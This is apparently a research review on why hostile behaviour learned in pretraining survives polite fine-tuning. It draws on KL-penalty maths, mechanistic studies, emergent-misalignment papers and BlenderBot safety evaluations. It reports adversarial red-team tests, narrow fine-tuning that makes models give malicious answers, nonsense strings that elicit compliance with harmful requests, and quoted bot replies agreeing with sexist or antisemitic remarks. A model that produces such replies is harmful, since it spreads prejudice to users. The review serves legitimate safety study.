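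$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original model and *π* is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the average of log(*π*/*π*<sub>0</sub>) over replies drawn from *π*. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant *β* sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the optimal model would give all the probability to the highest-scoring reply.

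The penalised problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives separately for each context:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability is the old one times exp(*r*/*β*), divided by *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. This solution is the best one because the objective can be rewritten as −*β* *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*π* ‖ *π*\*) + *β* log *Z*(*x*). The second term does not depend on *π*, and the first reaches its maximum, zero, when *π* equals *π*\*.

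Under this formula, training doesn't change the relative odds of two replies with the same reward. A finite penalty can make a hostile reply very rare but never impossible. Korbak and colleagues point out that a designer can instead set the probability of every text containing a curse word to zero and keep the relative odds of the rest, but this needs a rule that identifies every unwanted text.

In an invented example, a pretrained model gives hostile replies to 8% of friendly messages and 30% of insulting ones. Training uses *β* = 1 and teaches a penalty of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm) for hostile replies, but only to friendly messages. For those messages, the weight of hostile replies falls from 0.08 to 0.08 × exp(−2), or about 0.011, while the weight of other replies stays at 0.92. The new rate of hostile replies is 0.011 / 0.931, or about 1.2%. For insulting messages, every reply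 gets the same reward, so the rate stays at 30%.

| Messages in the test (invented figures) | Hostile replies before | Hostile replies after |
|---|---|---|
| All friendly | 8% | 1.2% |
| All insulting | 30% | 30% |
| 1% insulting | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| 50% insulting | 19% | 15.6% |

A developer who tests this model on ordinary users would see hostile replies fall by more than four-fifths. In an adversarial test of the same model, with an even mix of ordinary and insulting contexts, they would fall by less than one-fifth. If the penalty had extended to insulting contexts, the rate of hostile replies there would have fallen from 30% to about 5.5%.

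Ordinary fine-tuning resembles this only loosely. As Korbak and colleagues note, it minimises the divergence between the dataset and the model, so the pretrained model does not appear in the objective. The fine-tuned model stays close to its starting point because developers take relatively few steps at low learning rates. This may have much the same effect as a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in reinforcement learning, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the original model.

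A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, whether that behaviour is good or bad. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tested KL penalties in a setting where a Qwen model gave misaligned responses 29.6% of the time after standard fine-tuning. The strongest penalty cut this rate to 3.6% but also reduced accuracy on the intended task from 99.9% to 87.6%. The penalty helped because the model behaved better before standard fine-tuning than after it. If a developer started from a purely pretrained model, the penalty would make inherited harmful outputs harder to remove.

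### Wrappers over existing capabilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, examined what fine-tuning does to abilities a model already has. They used small models whose abilities they could specify or control. They built some with Tracr, which converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most text generators. They trained other transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, along with counting and indexing tasks.

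In the main experiment, the model learned during pretraining to count particular letters in a string, mostly *a*. Fine-tuning then trained it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one, without learning to count *b*.

Models that had rarely practised counting *b* in pretraining took this shortcut. They did well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on others. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of an ability that stays intact. They tested this idea in several ways:

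- **Pruning:** After fine-tuning at one-hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the ability to count *a* and damaged the new skill.
- **Probing:** A linear probe could usually still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal numbers, even when the model no longer gave that number as its answer.
- **Reverse fine-tuning:** The researchers trained the model to count *a* again and measured how quickly the ability returned.

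After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models that had counted *b* often in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000 steps. This was a modest saving over a comparison model that had never specialised in *a*, which took 4,500 steps and needed the higher learning rate.

The higher learning rate, one-tenth of the pretraining average, reduced the probe's accuracy in some models and altered a Tracr model's attention pattern when the data offered no shortcut. Gentle fine-tuning therefore commonly produces the wrapper, but stronger training can change more of the model.

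A second set of experiments more closely resembles fine-tuning on a polite dataset. Jain and colleagues pretrained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, some of which contained a plot twist. They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. One method only filtered twists out of the data, while two others added further steps. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again. The table gives the share of stories with a twist, as measured by a classifier, for models fine-tuned at the higher rate.

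| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

With filtering alone, 44% of stories still had a twist, compared with 12% for a model never trained on twists. At the lower learning rate, 69% did. Leaving twists out of the fine-tuning data did not teach the model to avoid them. Almost all of these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only about 16 stories, and small differences between rows mean little. The rapid return after 30 steps is clearer because it appears in all three fine-tuned models.

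The experiments on twists and letter counts used tiny models and did not test insults. The localised wrappers they found also differ from what researchers found in GPT-2 after preference training, where most of the effect came from small changes across thousands of neurons. In both kinds of study, however, the model kept its original ability after its output changed.

### Outputs change before representations

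Jain and colleagues mostly compared models before and after fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues tracked the process step by step in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026). They pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned them on strings that used only half of these expansions, without explicitly penalising the rest.

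The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the context, the models still represented it as equivalent to the permitted ones and could use it to predict the next token. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate. The number of steps needed to suppress the outputs was proportional to 1/*η*, and the number needed to lose the representations to 1/*η*². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression therefore takes 10 times as many steps and loss of the representations takes 100 times as many. This means that at a low learning rate, the model spends many more steps with the outputs suppressed but the representations still present.

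Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the weight updates. The data push consistently against deleted expansions, so those updates add up in proportion to the number of steps. Nothing in the data consistently protects or damages the underlying representations, which change only through random variation between batches. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance they cover grows with the square root of their number. When the researchers removed the consistent push after suppression, the representations deteriorated at the same pace as before, which supports this account. Adding a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this deterioration.

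An 8-layer model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone showed a similar pattern. It had almost stopped producing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. A little French training restored the language immediately if it came before step 100, but worked much less well later. Experiments on code models with up to 1.5 billion weights showed the same separation between output and representations only in limited cases.

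Fine-tuning can suppress behaviour even in contexts the dataset doesn't cover. In one experiment, the fine-tuning data contained no French, yet the model quickly became worse at predicting French text that followed French text. Whether fine-tuning on polite dialogue also suppresses abuse in abusive contexts depends on how the pretrained weights relate polite and abusive contexts. The French result may not carry over, because a switch in language is a much more uniform change than a switch in manners.

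### Elasticity and the size of the pretraining data

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation based on the amount of data. They call a model's tendency to keep or return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity". Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

The theory considers a model trained on a large dataset *D*<sub>1</sub>, such as pretraining text, a small one *D*<sub>2</sub>, such as safety examples, and an even smaller disturbance *D*<sub>3</sub>. Let *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> measure how poorly the model compresses the first two. As the disturbance grows, both get worse, at rates related by:

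$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the safety set, performance on the safety set deteriorates roughly 1,000 times as fast as performance on the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more. The first BlenderBot had more than 3,000 Reddit comments for every curated utterance, so the theorem would predict that its polite behaviour is thousands of times more fragile than the behaviour it learned from Reddit.

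That figure should not be taken literally, because the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Developers train on them in order, and the most recent examples can have far more influence than an equal number of earlier ones. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pretrained behaviour is easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved versions after each third of the training. Then they trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on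 a set of everyday instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the last version to the first and 0.235 in the other direction. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

The second prediction, rebound, is that a model with more safety training becomes unsafe faster when it is then trained on unsafe answers. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, but they became unsafe faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety also fell faster at first in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

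These results are consistent with elasticity, but the researchers produced the drop by training on unsafe answers. The drop shows how easily unsafe data can overturn safety training, which is different from a model drifting back without such data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) has since extended the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

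A more direct test is to change the pretraining data and keep the later training the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion weights. In one version, about 1% of the pretraining text was synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. They then trained all versions on the same 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. After this training, the models answered multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act, with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless behaviour. The standard model chose the harmful option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with the synthetic documents.

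Pretraining therefore still had an effect after a large amount of further training. Another version, pretrained with extra documents about AI systems behaving badly, chose the harmful option more often than the standard model before the later training (51% against 45%) but less often after it, so more text about bad behaviour did not always lead to worse behaviour.

### Fine-tuning as inference about the task or speaker

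Another explanation, which Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed in 2023, is that fine-tuning mainly changes which task a model infers from a prompt. Luo and colleagues cite their paper among the evidence that abilities apparently lost in fine-tuning can return with a differently worded prompt.

Others apply the same idea to speakers. Pretraining text comes from many kinds of people, so a model that predicts it well must distinguish between them. A simple way to write this is:

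$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, s)$$

Here *s* is a type of speaker, *p*(*s* | *x*) is the probability that this type is speaking in context *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) is the probability that such a speaker would give the reply *y*. Fine-tuning could change *p*(*s* | *x*) a great deal and leave *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*) almost untouched. A quarrelsome speaker would then be unlikely in most conversations, but the weights would still let the model reply as one.

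In *The Persona Selection Model*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character would give that reply in that context. This fits the formula for penalised training, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian update, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

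Suppose the model in the invented example has only two speakers, a courteous one who is hostile in 0.5% of replies and a quarrelsome one who is hostile in half. The starting rates of hostile replies, 8% in friendly contexts and 30% in insulting ones, then imply that the quarrelsome speaker has a probability of about 15% in friendly contexts and 60% in insulting ones. To bring the friendly rate down to 1.2%, training has to cut the odds of the quarrelsome speaker by a factor of about 13. Hostile replies in insulting contexts would fall from 30% to about 5.5% if the same cut applied there, but would stay at 30% if it applied only in friendly contexts.

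A model fine-tuned on polite conversations could learn to be courteous to everyone or only to courteous people. Both kinds of people would write the same friendly conversations, so the outcome depends on which pattern was already more probable after pretraining. Conversations in which someone answers an insult calmly would distinguish the two.

As evidence for their account, Marks and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on its fine-tuned version, which suggests that the two share many internal features. They also cite other researchers who found a direction in models' internal activations that existed before chat training and separates Assistant-like behaviour from other characters. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved the model away from the Assistant end of this direction and made its behaviour less Assistant-like. This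 could be how a hostile or distressed user brings out replies that never appear in ordinary use.

The wording of the training prompts also affects how broadly the model's behaviour changes. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general, but not if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The replies are nearly identical in both cases, but writing insecure code on request isn't evidence that the speaker is malicious.

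Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is. Fine-tuning also creates some new features, and current methods may find reused features more easily than new ones. Some meaningless strings of characters can make models comply with harmful requests, which is hard to explain as a change of character.

### When a small dataset changes behaviour broadly

Pretraining outweighs fine-tuning in some contexts but not all. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 6,000 examples of insecure code or bad advice on a single subject were enough to make GPT-4o give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In a mixed dataset, the effect appeared once somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were bad. After the insecure-code training, 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them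 to 0.5%.

The effect of fine-tuning on a narrow dataset varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight instruction-tuned models on each of 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on other subjects, including abusive content. They divided each increase by the largest increase possible, so 0 means no change and 1 means that every scored answer became bad. For abusive content, the average was 0.64 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.31 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.17 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.00 for Qwen3.8 27B.

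Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may reflect a general decline in ability. The result for Qwen3.8 may reflect its unusual architecture, because the fine-tuning method did not adjust much of the network. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, which suggests that the content of the replies caused the increase in the other models.

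Narrow fine-tuning can also damage useful behaviour well outside its subject. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning reduced scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. After training on a nutrition task, Qwen3-8B correctly acknowledged that a question was not about food only 10.7% of the time, down from 99.6%. The damage may depend on the training method. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to find the solution closest to the starting model, and often preserves existing abilities better than training on example replies.

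Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that it erodes earlier safety training. If so, much of the bad behaviour would be inherited from pretraining and had been suppressed by safety training. But *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found similar effects in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Losing safety training can't be the whole explanation in that case, although the model had still been trained to be helpful.

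The starting weights seem to matter even when a small dataset has a large effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal numbers for a set of test prompts before narrow fine-tuning. They could predict from these numbers alone how well aligned the answers to particular prompts would be after fine-tuning. This worked with numbers from either the purely pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the internal numbers for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions, which would be expected if both depend on many of the same weights.

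## What dialogue models say after fine-tuning on polite conversations

In 2020, Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research counted chatbots' bad replies before and after fine-tuning on polite conversations, which is one way to see how much of a pretrained model's behaviour remains. Their models are small by current standards, but the comparison is fairly clean because both versions started from the same pretrained weights and neither had any safety training.

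### One model before and after fine-tuning

The pretrained version had 2.7 billion weights and had trained only on Reddit comments. The fine-tuned version, BST 2.7B, is the first BlenderBot.

Fine-tuning achieved its main purpose. When judges compared conversations with the two versions, 61% chose the fine-tuned one, BST 2.7B, as the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

The researchers measured safety using three kinds of context. A safety classifier labelled replies to 2,000 contexts from Reddit and 2,000 from ConvAI2, one of the four fine-tuning sets, using a part that the model had not trained on. Each model also replied to 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a bot, and three people judged whether each reply was acceptable.

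| Context | Who judged | Bad replies before fine-tuning | Bad replies after fine-tuning | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Classifier | 8.1% | 1.8% | 4.8 times lower |
| Reddit | Classifier | 19.3% | 10.0% | 2.2 times lower |
| Adversarial | People | 42.8% | 45.0% | 1.1 times higher |

In percentage points, the Reddit contexts improved more than the ConvAI2 contexts (9.3 against 6.3), but only because there were more bad replies to remove. Odds allow a fairer comparison. The odds of a bad reply are the number of bad replies divided by the number of good ones, so the last column compares:

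$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of bad replies before fine-tuning and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share afterwards. For ConvAI2, the odds of a bad reply fell by a factor of 4.8, from 0.088 to 0.018.

Using odds also lets us compare these results with the formula for penalised training, in which a fixed penalty on hostile replies divides their odds by the same number in every context. If fine-tuning had worked this way, a 4.8-fold reduction in the odds would have left 4.7% bad replies in Reddit contexts and 13.5% in adversarial ones. The actual figures were 10.0% and 45.0%. The benefit of the polite conversations shrank as contexts became less like them, and it disappeared in the adversarial test.

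Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the first two rows. If we treat the replies as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 3.3-fold to 6.9-fold for ConvAI2 and 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold for Reddit. The adversarial result is much less precise because it comes from only 180 conversations, and it is consistent with anything from a 1.4-fold reduction to a 1.7-fold increase.

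### Problems with the comparison

The most obvious problem is that the judge changed. Part of the drop from a 2.2-fold benefit to none could come from the switch to human judges, who also notice replies that are harmful only in context.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It flagged 3.9% of the replies that people wrote in ConvAI2, but only 1.8% of BST 2.7B's replies in the same contexts. Many of the flagged BST 2.7B replies may be false alarms, in which case fine-tuning reduced truly offensive replies in these contexts by a factor of more than 4.8.

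The adversarial conversations were also harder on the fine-tuned model. They came from attacks on six bots, thirty from each, and all six were BST 2.7B or variants. None came from attacks on the Reddit-only version. Xu and colleagues found that crowdworkers had more success later in a conversation, probably because they had learned that bot's weaknesses. A test made from attacks on the pretrained version might have shown some benefit from fine-tuning. The result is better understood as evidence that polite fine-tuning gave no measurable protection in situations that people had already found to be difficult for the fine-tuned model.

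The judges' severity estimates suggest a slight improvement, but the numbers are too small to show a real change. Replies that the judges thought most people would find unsafe fell from 27 to 22 out of 180, while milder problems became more common.

Still, the test could detect large differences. A smaller model that the researchers had steered towards a hostile style gave acceptable replies only 21.1% of the time. The five ordinary models they tested, including GPT-2 and two settings of DialoGPT, scored between 52.8% and 61.7%.

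Decoding settings can also affect such comparisons. Requiring DialoGPT to write at least 20 tokens lowered the share of flagged replies from 21.4% to 10.0% in Reddit contexts but raised it from 4.4% to 7.9% in ConvAI2 contexts.

### The same pattern in BlenderBot 3

The technical report *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot that Meta built from OPT-175B, its pretrained model with 175 billion weights. The researchers compared the two models without any safety filter. For every kind of context, they counted a reply as unsafe if at least one of three automatic tools flagged it: a safety classifier, a word list or Perspective API.

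A pretrained model needs a prompt to act as a chatbot, so OPT was tested once with instructions alone and once with example exchanges added.

| Context | OPT, instructions only | OPT, with examples | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5.0% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Real-world noise | 12.8% | 13.9% | 4.4% |
| Unsafe, not adversarial | 38.9% | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| Unsafe, adversarial | 22.2% | 30.0% | 27.8% |

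Compared with OPT given only instructions, BlenderBot 3 had odds of an unsafe reply that were 4.7 times lower in safe contexts, 3.2 times lower in noisy ones and 2.3 times lower in unsafe but non-adversarial ones. In adversarial contexts, its odds were 1.3 times higher. Compared with OPT given examples, its odds were about 6.4, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.1 times lower in the same four contexts. In both comparisons, the benefit shrinks from safe to adversarial contexts much as it did in 2020, and here a change of judge cannot explain the pattern.

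The precise ratios are less reliable. All the percentages are multiples of 1/180, so each probably comes from 180 replies, and the 1.1% in safe contexts would be only two of them. BlenderBot 3 is also a less direct test of fine-tuning on polite conversation, because its fine-tuning data included question answering, booking tasks and SaFeRDialogues, a dataset for teaching a bot to recover after it has said something unsafe. Its fine-tuning also included some of the original pretraining tasks, partly to preserve the model's general language ability.

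Both comparisons show that bad behaviour survives fine-tuning, but because neither changed the pretraining data, they cannot show how the chatbots would have behaved if they had been pretrained on gentler text. Tice and colleagues did change the pretraining data, so their experiment is better evidence on that point.

### Is the model copying the user?

In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones. Offensive messages clearly increased the risk, but the offensive replies to inoffensive messages suggest that copying does not explain most bad replies. However, these figures combine bots with and without safety measures, and many of the inoffensive messages were questions designed to provoke bad replies.

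Si, Backes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Why So Toxic?* with far more messages, none written to trick a bot. They used a small BlenderBot with about 90 million weights, pretrained on Reddit and fine-tuned on the same four polite datasets. They sampled a million comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum known for abuse, and others from four sections of Reddit. The bot replied to each comment separately, and Perspective API scored both the comment and the reply. A score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

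The researchers reported each combination as a share of all pairs. The rates in this table are those shares divided by the number of toxic or non-toxic comments.

| Source of comments | Toxic replies to toxic comments | Toxic replies to non-toxic comments | Share of all toxic replies that followed a non-toxic comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics | 11.3% | 7.3% | 62% |
| Reddit, politics | 6.5% | 1.2% | 48% |
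| Reddit, world news | 5.0% | 0.8% | 45% |
| Reddit, funny | 4.3% | 0.6% | 40% |
| Reddit, movies | 4.0% | 0.5% | 47% |

On Reddit, the bot was about six to eight times as likely to give a toxic reply to a toxic comment as to a non-toxic one. But non-toxic comments are much more common, so nearly half of the toxic replies were still responses to them. On 4chan, most of the toxic replies were responses to non-toxic comments. The bot therefore could not have produced a large share of its toxic replies simply by copying abusive words from the comments.

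Some of the comments rated non-toxic still invited prejudice. One asked whether a man was "for us or for the Jews", and Perspective gave it a toxicity score of only 0.311. The bot's reply, that Jews were not welcome, was openly hostile and scored 0.879. Such replies were especially likely after questions and after comments about race, gender and politics. Perspective may have wrongly flagged some of these replies as toxic.

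Si and colleagues did not test BlenderBot before fine-tuning, so they could not trace these replies to the pretrained weights. They did test a second bot, pretrained on the same collection of Reddit data but fine-tuned on Twitter messages. In all four Reddit sections, it gave roughly twice as many toxic replies as BlenderBot. With 4chan comments, however, 7.0% of its replies were toxic, compared with 8.4% of BlenderBot's. The Twitter bot was also much larger, so the difference may not come from the fine-tuning data alone, but this is another case in which the advantage of polite fine-tuning disappeared in more hostile contexts.

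### Is the model agreeing with the user?

It is harder to tell whether a model inherited a harmful output from pretraining when it agrees with the user than when it copies the user's words. In one of the adversarial conversations that Xu and colleagues published, a person says that old people are gross. BST 2.7B agrees, then says that it likes going to the park with its dogs. When someone says that women belong in the home, it replies "They sure do" and says it wishes it had more time to spend with them in retirement. When a user describes looking for things to steal in the park, the model says that this sounds like fun.

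The replies have a friendly tone, and only the first contains offensive words. They sound much like the small talk in the fine-tuning data, but they respond to statements that such data rarely contains.

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of agreement. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half of them chosen because a classifier had rated the last comment offensive. DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit conversations, and GPT-3 each replied to every thread. Five crowdworkers labelled whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed or disagreed with each earlier comment. The researchers accepted a label of "offensive" or "agree" if at least two workers chose it.

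Reddit users agreed with 41.6% of offensive comments but only 12.9% of safe ones. The researchers suggest that users who dislike an offensive comment tend not to reply, so the replies come mostly from those who share its view. A model trained on these threads learns from those replies, and its training data has no record of the users who stayed silent. DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

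This suggests that models can pick up the tendency to agree, like the tendency to copy, in pretraining.

Fine-tuning may also contribute to harmful outputs. In a second test, Baheti and colleagues gave several models 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. Two people judged the replies, and a third settled disagreements.

| Model | Offensive replies | Agreed with the comment | Disagreed | Neutral |
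|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% |

BlenderBot (BST 2.7B) was the least offensive of the four models in this test, but it agreed with offensive comments most often. It did so in 65 replies, compared with 53 for DialoGPT, a difference that could be chance. Baheti and colleagues noticed that BlenderBot often began with phrases such as "I know right?", though its style was otherwise kind and empathetic. It also disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT. Of the replies that took a side, 64% of BlenderBot's agreed with the offensive comment, compared with 75% of DialoGPT's. BlenderBot therefore seems to respond more directly to what people say, and does not simply agree with everything.

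These two models differ in more than their fine-tuning. Baheti and colleagues also compared DialoGPT with a version they had fine-tuned on Reddit replies that a classifier labelled safe. On 500 offensive threads, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, a 2.2-fold reduction in odds, but the share of replies that agreed with the thread rose from 13.8% to 18.4%.

Both results come from automatic classifiers. The offensiveness classifier had also helped to choose the training replies, which may make the improvement look larger than it was. The agreement classifier performed poorly, scoring about 0.41 out of a perfect 1 at detecting agreement with the previous comment. When the researchers fine-tuned only on replies that were both safe and neutral, measured agreement fell to 9.0%. Making replies less offensive does not automatically make a model less likely to agree with offensive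 statements, but the choice of training examples can affect both.

*BlenderBot 3*, by contrast, suggests that fine-tuning made agreement with hateful statements less common. The paper compares how often OPT and BlenderBot 3 showed signs of agreeing with a set of these statements. When OPT was prompted with instructions only, 75.7% of its replies contained no negative words such as "not", and 76.2% had positive sentiment. For BlenderBot 3, the figures were 40.8% and 55.5%. Both measures are crude, and BlenderBot 3's training data on recovering from unsafe replies may have contributed to the difference.

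Polite fine-tuning therefore has no single effect on agreement. When a fine-tuned model endorses something hateful, the prejudice may come from pretraining, or fine-tuning may have taught the model to be agreeable even when that does harm. Strictly, only the first is an inherited output. Comparing the pretrained and fine-tuned models on the same offensive comments could help distinguish these causes, provided that the comparison counts agreement separately from insults.

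### A therapy chatbot fine-tuned on 179 sessions

Small fine-tuning datasets are common in specialised applications. *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (Wang, Williams and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2 on transcripts of therapy for people caring for a family member with dementia, using 179 sessions for training and 60 for testing. The training text was less than 7 megabytes, while GPT-2 had been pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text, several thousand times as much.

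For the test, the researchers chose 308 exchanges in which the therapist had responded with encouraging words such as "good" or "nice". They gave the caregiver's words to GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning and compared the replies with the therapist's.

| Measure | Therapists | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing no English words | not measured | 5.8% | 40.6% |
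| Average length in words | 14.1 | 75.2 | 18.4 |
| Positive adjectives (score) | 1.72 | −0.07 | 0.32 |
| Negative adjectives (score) | −1.04 | 0.19 | −0.24 |
| Joy (score) | 2.82 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning changed the length of replies far more than their emotional tone. It closed about 93% of the gap in length between GPT-2 and the therapists, but only 35% of the gap in negative adjectives, 22% in positive adjectives and 6% in joy. For words expressing trust, the fine-tuned model scored further from the therapists than the original did. The length and sentiment figures leave out exchanges in which either the original or the fine-tuned model produced no words.

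This fits the idea that a small dataset can quickly teach a new format without changing much of the content. But it is weak evidence for inherited harm, because sentiment scores do not measure abuse and some of the replies that lowered them were reasonable. In one example of a negative response, a caregiver describes a family conflict and the fine-tuned model says that it must have been stressful for many people. The test also exaggerates the gap, because it used only exchanges in which the therapist's reply contained an encouraging word.

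Wang and colleagues describe only one plainly inappropriate reply: GPT-2, before fine-tuning, answered a polite remark with sexual slang. After fine-tuning, it answered the same remark with "Well, thank you." The researchers did not count inappropriate replies, so their study cannot show how many remained after fine-tuning.

The increase in empty replies was a more immediate problem. In two out of five exchanges, a distressed caregiver would have received only question marks, underscores or stray characters. The researchers suggest this happened because the fragmentary sentences in the transcripts were too unlike the web text GPT-2 was trained on.

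### BlenderBot 3 in public use

Meta's release of BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 produced some evidence on how often ordinary users encounter bad replies. Within days, Fortune (2022) reported that users had seen the bot display antisemitic stereotypes and repeat claims denying an election result.

Meta's first figures for such replies were very low, but they may be undercounts. According to the technical report, users had flagged about 15 of the large model's 9,197 messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate. A few days after the launch, Meta updated its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), with a figure of 0.11% for 260,000 messages. Only a quarter of participants had given any feedback, however, and a user who sees an offensive reply may leave without flagging it.

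Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later analysed 2.76 million of the bot's messages from August to November 2022. Users had again flagged about 0.1% as inappropriate. The researchers then had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample, and at least two of the three considered 1.1% of the messages inappropriate. At that rate, the whole collection would contain about 30,000 inappropriate messages, roughly eleven times as many as users had flagged.

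Users were also unreliable when they did mark a message as inappropriate. Crowdworkers rated 45.8% of those messages as good. Some of this is ordinary disagreement about what is offensive, and some users may have given false feedback on purpose.

The bot sent inappropriate messages much more often in adversarial conversations, which the researchers defined as those where the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. About a quarter of conversations met this definition. In these, 2.4% of the bot's messages were inappropriate, compared with 0.59% in the rest. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because the flagged messages included the bot's own. Users were much ruder than the bot, with 23.0% of their messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in the others.

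The bot sent about 12 messages in an average ordinary conversation. At a rate of 0.59% per message, about one ordinary conversation in 15 would contain at least one inappropriate reply if such replies occurred independently. The true figure is probably lower, because inappropriate replies tend to cluster in the same conversations.

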